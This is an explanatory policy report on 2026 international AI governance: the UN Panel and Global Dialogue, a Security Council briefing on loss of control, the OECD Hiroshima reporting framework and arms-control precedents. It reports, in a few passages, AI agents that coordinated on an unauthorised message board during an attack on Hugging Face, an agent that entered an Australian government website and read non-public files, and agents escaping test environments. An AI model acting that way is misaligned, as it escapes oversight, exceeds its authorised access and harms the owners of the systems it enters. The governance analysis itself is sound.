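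The preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. The Panel warned that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities, and Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) reports its finding that nobody can guarantee the technology will not cause catastrophic harm. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

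The Panel can also publish short briefs between reports. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes one issued in September on AI agents, which covered the July attack on Hugging Face, including the unauthorised message board OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate. Two months from incident to brief is fast for the UN. Such a brief gives every government the same account of an event, including those without their own experts, but the Panel can assess only what companies and investigators have made available.

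### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel provides evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the European Union's delegate said this was the first meeting on AI governance to bring together all UN members.

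Published attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The EU's diplomatic service, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, and the German foundation FES, in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), reports around 4,000 people. Two other large digital conferences took place in Geneva that week, which may account for some of the difference.

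Safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, and human rights. The United Nations programme paired it with "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which means making different countries' rules work together. Guterres wanted more than that. In the United Nations transcript of the safety session, co-chair Rebecca Finlay recalls that on the opening day he stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them.

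The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four "areas of emerging convergence" in the co-chairs' summary. States broadly agreed that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks, that poorer countries need investment and skills, that human rights, and children especially, need protection throughout an AI system's life, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four areas mentions frontier models, testing before release or the loss of human control.

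Some participants wanted a text that governments could negotiate. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended a roadmap with annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss and share good practice, so the co-chairs could record agreement but not create obligations. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

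Delegates did agree on some points useful for safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), which covers several of the year's meetings, found general agreement that independent evaluation should extend beyond government AI safety institutes. Participants also wanted more data from AI systems in use, although they saw obstacles to collecting it. An evaluation standard could build on these points.

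### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France, which held the presidency in September 2026, called the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. The French foreign minister chaired the meeting on 23 September.

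France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This matters legally because the Security Council can impose duties only after it finds a threat to peace. A European diplomat told Reuters that losing control of AI fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. The diplomat wondered whether algorithms interacting with one another could one day start a war.

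Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, all wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives a detailed account of their other requests:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc.
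- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them.
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
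- Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. He warned against leaving powerful AI to a few companies and countries, and recommended open-source tools.

A licence would be the most demanding of these measures, since a regulator could refuse it. The Panel may not prescribe policy, so Bengio went beyond what he and his colleagues can put in their reports. He also rejected the companies' claim that they cannot slow down, and Stanciuc quotes him as telling the ambassadors, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." In a prisoner's dilemma, both he and the companies have a point, because each company can slow down at any time but loses by doing so alone.

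Altman's condition would be a strict performance rule if it were law, but because it comes from the head of a company, that company judges whether its own evidence is strong. Amodei's ban on biological weapons looks like the easiest proposal for all permanent members to accept, but much of it exists already. The laws that resolution 1540 requires cover someone who uses a chatbot to make a weapon for a private group, because the prohibition applies whatever tools he uses. A new agreement would add most if it put duties on the developer, such as testing whether a model can help with such work and blocking it if so.

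The member states differed mainly on who should make the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the French foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI, and that his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and he rejected "a global regulatory scheme".

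The Panel found a shortage of expertise in most countries, which gives Kratsios's premise some support, though the premise is at least as good a reason to pool evaluators as to leave each country to train its own. The Council did not vote on a draft at this briefing, but the American statement left little doubt about how a vote on binding limits would go.

### A divided vote in November

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Assembly itself was due to decide in December, although some headlines said it had already adopted the draft.

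The draft's stated purpose is to support the Panel and the Dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) says the draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI. It also reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and that Brazil, India and China voted for it. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI, and excludes military uses. UN talks on AI weapons run separately, and 72news.ru reports that delegates have put them off until 2028.

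These accounts, from Russia's UN mission and Russian media, present the opposing votes as Western obstruction, but many Western countries had supported the Panel in February. Sputnik itself reports that the disagreements were clearest over technology sharing and development aid, so the vote probably reflects division over those issues, and over the sponsor, more than over safety. Even so, the Assembly began with a consensus on AI in 2024, and some members are now voting against a text that supports bodies they helped create. The cybercrime negotiations were just as divided at the start, so a later treaty is still possible.

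### Too large and too slow?

Critics of the UN can point to how slowly it set up the Panel and the Dialogue. After leaders promised both in September 2024, diplomats took eleven months to agree on the terms and almost six more to appoint the Panel. The first Dialogue came 21 months after the promise and lasted two days. Neither body has any power over companies. A treaty with inspections and penalties would be far more contentious, and any of the 193 governments could use the talks to bargain for something else.

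The UN's large membership also seems unnecessary if the aim is to slow a race that only a handful of companies can win. Two governments could achieve most of that slowdown by agreeing on limits for their own developers. They might find it easier to share sensitive information with each other than with nearly two hundred delegations.

The usual reply is that other AI forums leave out most of the world. The advisory body that Guterres appointed in 2023 examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them and only seven belonged to all. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms". Her concern is widespread.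 In the Assembly's September debate, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

Countries without frontier developers can be harmed by a failure elsewhere. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government website in June and read non-public files. Such countries could also influence the race, either by hosting data centres for a company that wants to escape stricter rules or by closing their markets to a model that has not passed its tests. Their support would make a standard harder to evade, and they are more likely to give it if they helped to write the standard.

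The reply is therefore a good reason to bring a standard to the UN, but a weaker reason to begin negotiations there. A small group could draft the first limits, and the Assembly could later open them to all countries. The Center on International Cooperation's review of the September meetings similarly describes like-minded coalitions and a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents developing alongside the UN's universal processes, where these efforts might eventually come together. The twenty-country call for control of frontier models, for instance, began outside the UN.

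### The UN's bodies against the five tests

The UN comes closest to covering those racing to build AGI, since the United States and China both take part in its main bodies. But participation alone does not bind them to rules, and the United States opposes giving the UN authority over AI.

No UN body has set a limit that AI models could be measured against. The Panel can help by establishing which tests of dangerous capabilities scientists trust, but it can't set the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, because that decision belongs to governments.

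The Panel can explain an incident after it becomes public, but it would not detect a secret training run because it has no inspectors and no access of its own to models or data centres. A breach would also go unpunished, because the Dialogue can't penalise anyone and only the Security Council can order UN sanctions, which the states with most of the frontier developers can veto.

The Panel's September brief is a promising sign that standards could be revised in time, because it gave governments new evidence within about two months, well before the next annual report. Governments would still need a procedure for turning that evidence into stricter rules, and the next Dialogue, in May 2027, has no power to adopt rules.

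## What can the OECD do, and what has it done?

The OECD's Council can adopt rules that bind the organisation's members, whereas the UN General Assembly can only recommend limits on AI developers. The Council has not yet adopted binding rules for AI, but the OECD runs a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe their own safety work.

### Decisions, Recommendations and conventions

According to the OECD, its members have produced more than 500 legal instruments since 1961. The strongest kind is a Decision, which binds every member except those that abstain when the Council adopts it. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States could block a Decision on frontier models, or abstain and let the other 37 members go ahead. As with a treaty, those members would then have to write the rule into national law.

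An OECD Recommendation creates no legal duty, but governments that adopt one make a political commitment to follow it as far as they can. Members can also negotiate a treaty at the OECD, as they did on the bribery of foreign officials. Non-members can adhere to Recommendations and may join these treaties.

The OECD relies heavily on peer review to check whether governments keep their commitments. States examine one another's conduct against a common rule and publish what they find. In the bribery reviews, according to the website anticor.world, two countries chosen by lot examine a third. Their experts study its laws, meet its officials and recommend improvements. They can embarrass a government but can't fine it. If OECD members agreed on how governments should supervise AI developers, peer reviewers could examine how well each government does so.

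### The AI Principles

The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on AI, usually called the AI Principles, in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. It was the first standard on AI that governments had agreed on. The United States supported it, and in June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from it.

The five principles for developers and users of AI concern shared prosperity, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. Under the 2024 text, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but only "as appropriate". The text sets no test that a model must pass and no level of risk at which a developer must stop, so a company that skipped a month of testing to launch before a rival would not clearly violate it.

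Although the Recommendation is not binding, the European Union based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the Recommendation's definition. Wording agreed at the OECD can therefore later become binding law.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct that is closer to a safety standard for AI developers. It came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which Japan began as the group's president. The code lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks before release and publishing what their systems can and can't do.

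The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire on 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The final version opened in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

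### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives one frontier developer's answers. One of the first questions is how the company tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, and the answer is a single sentence directing readers to a section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its website. The report answers 36 of the 39 questions wholly or partly by pointing to the hub. The other three questions are whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks (the complete answer is "yes"), how it trains staff, and how users learn that they are dealing with an AI.

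A few answers are more informative. For example, Anthropic states that it publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model and its test results. The hub is also quite detailed, but Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. In June 2026, the report's links led to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, which by then explained how the company complies with California's Senate Bill 53, a law that had not yet passed when Anthropic filed its report.

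A more important change concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the report also mentions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026. This didn't make its 2025 report false, because a company only has to attest that its answers were true at the time of submission.

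OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day, is much fuller. OpenAI explains that a model with "High" capabilities needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capabilities needs them before further development. It also names outside testers, including METR. But OpenAI itself decides which level a model has reached and when the safeguards are sufficient.

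### What nobody checks

OECD staff confirm that a company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided links that work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report could therefore pass even if every statement about safety in it were false. The OECD may remove a company from its list of participants if the company turns out to have given inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report, but nobody is assigned to check for either.

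An independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), covered the first 24 reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. It found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described their safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked. Large companies tended to rely on links, while smaller ones with less published material answered more directly.

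The OECD (2025) was more favourable, concluding that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may be true, but the OECD's analysis relied on the same unverified answers.

### Who has reported?

Twenty-five organisations published reports in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of November 2026, another 35 reports had appeared under a revised version of the framework, according to the OECD's list. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, as did many organisations that have no part in the race, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school.

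Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the French developer Mistral are free to report but have not done so in either round. DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers cannot report. An organisation can take part only if its country belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that now works within the OECD, or has adhered to the AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions.

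The missing companies include some with poor safety records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic, which has reported twice, received the highest grade. This is weak evidence that reporting improves safety, because the institute gives credit for transparency, and a company that already publishes a lot will score well and find the OECD's questions easy. The grades do suggest that the framework attracts careful companies more readily than careless ones.

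### Version 2.0 and AI agents

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework in May 2026, when more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which makes it easier to count the organisations that claim to follow a practice. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* reports that model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI no longer receive exactly the same questions. The OECD also simplified the form for small firms and added questions about AI agents.

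The first results on agents come from 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the reporting organisations build or use agents. Twenty of those described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

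The wider assessment matters because an agent's ability to do harm depends partly on its surroundings. A model that can find security flaws is more dangerous if it also has internet access and someone else's password. However, the 31 organisations range from frontier developers to very small firms, so governments can learn little about the companies closest to AGI from a figure such as eight out of 26. They would learn more from a separate count for frontier developers and a list of those that had not assessed the whole system.

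### Incidents and the evaluation gap

The OECD has also tried to give governments a common vocabulary for AI failures. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms, for example, people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so investigators can use the term to record near misses. An agent that breaks into another company's computers has probably caused an incident, while one that escapes its test environment without doing harm has caused a hazard.

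In 2025 the OECD followed this with a common reporting format, so that regulators in different countries could record the same facts about an incident. It also runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, based on news reports. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* links to the monitor's entry on the agents that escaped from testing in 2026. Because the monitor depends on the press, it can't include an escape that a company has kept secret.

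Existing laws don't fully close this gap. The attack on Hugging Face was one of the most serious incidents of the year, but officials in California said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under state law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The OECD's definitions are broad but carry no duty to report. If legislators added one, companies would have to report hazards as well as incidents.

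The OECD has also published work on the evaluation gap, the difference between how AI performs in tests and in use. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 OECD blog post, the outside expert Lee Tiedrich describes two causes: inflated test results and test conditions that differ from the real world. The OECD's online catalogue of tools and metrics helps organisations find ways to test their systems, but no OECD instrument specifies which of these tests a frontier model must pass.

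### Would the framework restrain a developer?

Several leading American companies take part in the framework, but Meta and xAI do not, and Chinese companies cannot. The framework sets no measurable limits on participants, so a company with very weak precautions can answer every question correctly by describing them.

Whether anyone detects that a company's conduct contradicts its report depends on chance. A former employee or a journalist might notice, and the published report would make the contradiction easier to prove. The penalty would probably still be small, since a developer would lose far less by being removed from an OECD web page than it could gain by cutting safety work.

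The framework does better on revision. The OECD replaced the first version after about 15 months, which is quick for an intergovernmental body, and included agents in the second. The reports come more slowly. OpenAI's reports appeared in April 2025 and October 2026, almost 18 months apart, although the OECD's rules call for one every year. The OECD spent part of that time changing the form, but a developer can release several models in 18 months.

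### What would have to change?

Suppose OECD members wanted a performance rule on biological weapons like the one described earlier. Once they had agreed on a test and a limit, developers would report each model's result before release, instead of describing their general approach once a year.

Someone would also have to check the answers. Evaluators who don't work for the developer could repeat the test and send the full results to a national authority with the power to stop the release. Peer reviewers from other countries could then examine whether the authority did its job. This would fit the OECD's experience, since its reviewers examine governments. They would not need to inspect companies.

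The Council could make these duties binding with a Decision. But if the United States abstained, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to comply only where other members' laws applied to them, for example when selling in those countries. A convention would have the same weakness if the United States refused to ratify it.

China would have to join another way. If it adhered to the AI Principles, its developers could start filing reports, but they would face limits only if China also adhered to the stricter instrument. China has little reason to accept rules it had no part in writing, so OECD members would probably have to invite it to the negotiations from the start. They have let non-members join binding OECD arrangements before, including the one on safety tests for chemicals.

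### Is voluntary reporting a good first step?

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that it is already in place, while there is no binding rule. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its procedures. Governments also gain a common set of questions that they could later write into law. Alliancy quotes Hector de Rivoire of Microsoft as saying, in French, that structured information-sharing had become indispensable to "our collective resilience".

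However, the framework may never become stricter, because companies take part on the understanding that their answers can't hurt them. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose their weaknesses. They also note that participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to scoring or ranking reports. If the OECD began to check answers while participation remained voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could leave. A published report might also make a company look supervised when nobody is supervising it, which could reduce the pressure for a law.

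The 2026 changes partly support the critics. Version 2.0 made answers easier to compare, but the OECD put much of its effort into attracting small firms, which are not racing to build AGI. According to the OECD, ministers in the Global Partnership on AI also want broader participation and an easier form. Voluntary reporting could still be a useful first step if governments used the same questions in a mandatory scheme for frontier developers, with independent checks from the start. More voluntary reports from companies outside the race would do little to bring about such a scheme.

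## What do arms control agreements show about rules between rivals?

The OECD's questionnaire works only if companies describe themselves honestly. Governments negotiating over weapons usually assume the other side will cheat if it can, so arms control is a close precedent for a safety standard among rivals who distrust each other. Arms control has a mixed record. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s, but the Soviet Union broke the treaty banning biological weapons on a huge scale, and more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has produced no limits.

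| Agreement or proposal | What it would limit | Who checks | What a cheat could gain | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All dangerous nuclear work | An international authority that also owns the plants | A monopoly on the bomb | States never adopted it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons in countries that had not tested one by 1967 | Inspectors from a UN-linked agency | A bomb that its neighbours lack | Nine countries now have nuclear weapons |
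| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Nobody | A weapon that its rivals have given up | The Soviet Union cheated for almost twenty years |
| Autonomous weapons talks (since 2014) | Nothing yet | Nobody | Weapons that react faster than people | States extended the talks to 2028 |

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and during that time it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the offer failed and what people who want to control AI might learn from it.

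The most detailed American plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced for the State Department in March 1946. The consultants thought inspection alone would not work, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. Any such plant outside the authority's control would be a breach whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended. States could still run power stations on fuel from the authority.

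The authority would have spread its plants over several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have some on theirs, so countries could join without giving up much security. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He opened by telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). In his version, private companies would go on mining and refining uranium, and the authority would own only the most dangerous plants. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Five days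 later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the permanent members would keep their veto.

Each plan required the other side to go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, and that it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Negotiators can sometimes solve this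 problem by exchanging many small concessions, but that was hard here because a single survey would have revealed much of what the Soviet Union wanted to hide.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto. Several of his American critics thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty by building bombs, the others could respond with anything up to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the public so often that the veto issue was essential that he had little room to retreat.

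Secrecy was a more serious obstacle. The American military wanted to know what the Soviet Union was doing, and Stalin firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence. The United States had secrets too, such as the small number of its bombs and its attempt to buy up the world's best uranium.

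In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet support. Better diplomacy would probably not have changed the outcome, because Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials thought they could stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, considered Soviet industry too backward to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

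This is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs. One is that countries may be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement. Once a country is sure it could retaliate after an attack, more warheads add little to its security, but nobody yet knows of a level at which more AI capability stops being useful. Still, the episode shows that a radical idea can quickly become government policy. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the world's most powerful state, had formally proposed international ownership of its most important military technology.

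### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

In 1968 governments settled for a less ambitious agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Those five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

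The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. (It also looks after the accident conventions that states agreed after Chernobyl.) A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts much as a bank does, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find when they weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. The basic sum for each plant is:

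unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 50 kg and has 88 kg left. Then 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, some plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may have been slightly wrong.

The agency judges how much such a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

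The significant quantity is an unusually good example of a measurable limit because the number has a basis in physics and both sides can weigh the material. But if a very large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency needs cameras and seals partly because the accounts alone can't rule out that a significant quantity is missing.

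Accounting also can't reveal a plant that a government has not declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They checked what Iraq declared and found nothing wrong with it. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also report activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and a state that plans to cheat has a reason to refuse it.

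The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped to keep the number of nuclear powers down. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then went through years of its production records to check that it had hidden nothing. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

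Inspectors caught North Korea cheating, but nobody could impose a sufficient penalty. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. North Korea refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Under the compliance condition, the chance of detection was high enough, but the expected penalty was too low for a government that was willing to let its people go hungry.

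### The nuclear regime in 2026

Iran's case involves both a suspected breach and attacks on places that inspectors need to visit. A 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67% uranium-235, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran stayed within that limit. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

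On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards duties. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This chronology comes from the IAEA's November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. A second war began in February 2026.

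*UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the first strikes. This contains 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and it is uncertain what happened to the uranium. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore can't conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material. This is not a finding that Iran has built a bomb. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at the board's November meeting.

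Iran has a motive to keep inspectors out if it wants a bomb. But it may have a motive even if it doesn't want one, because a report on where its uranium is now would help anyone planning another air strike.

The treaty's wider bargain is also under strain. In May, its 191 parties ended a four-week review without a common text, the third failure in a row (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, this time Iran. Delegates had already weakened the draft heavily, and had removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after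 four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

The NPT still binds its members despite the failure. But the failure added to an old complaint that the nuclear powers enforce the ban on others more eagerly than they pursue disarmament. An AI treaty that let today's leaders in AI keep their most capable models and forbade everyone else to build equally capable ones would invite the same complaint.

### A ban without inspectors

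The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. They may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful work such as making vaccines, but only in types and quantities that the work justifies. The convention does not provide for laboratory inspections. A state that suspects another of breaking the rules can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or its ally may hold a veto.

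In the early 1970s this seemed an acceptable risk. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials doubted the weapons had much military use, so a country that cheated seemed to have little to gain.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, but around the time it signed, it was expanding a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.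 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, seventeen years after the convention had come into force.

Members then tried to add the missing inspections. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

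The American delegation's main objections were that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. Addressing one objection would worsen the other, because inspectors who saw more would catch more cheats but also learn more secrets. Both objections were reasonable. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample and clean its equipment before inspectors arrive, so there is no biological equivalent of the significant quantity. Drug companies keep valuable strains and production methods in the rooms that inspectors would need to enter. But the convention's members still have no inspectorate, and the Soviet case had already shown the danger of going without one.

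### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making each decision. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, which put pressure on the states at the review conference that November.

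The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Delegates gave a group of government experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

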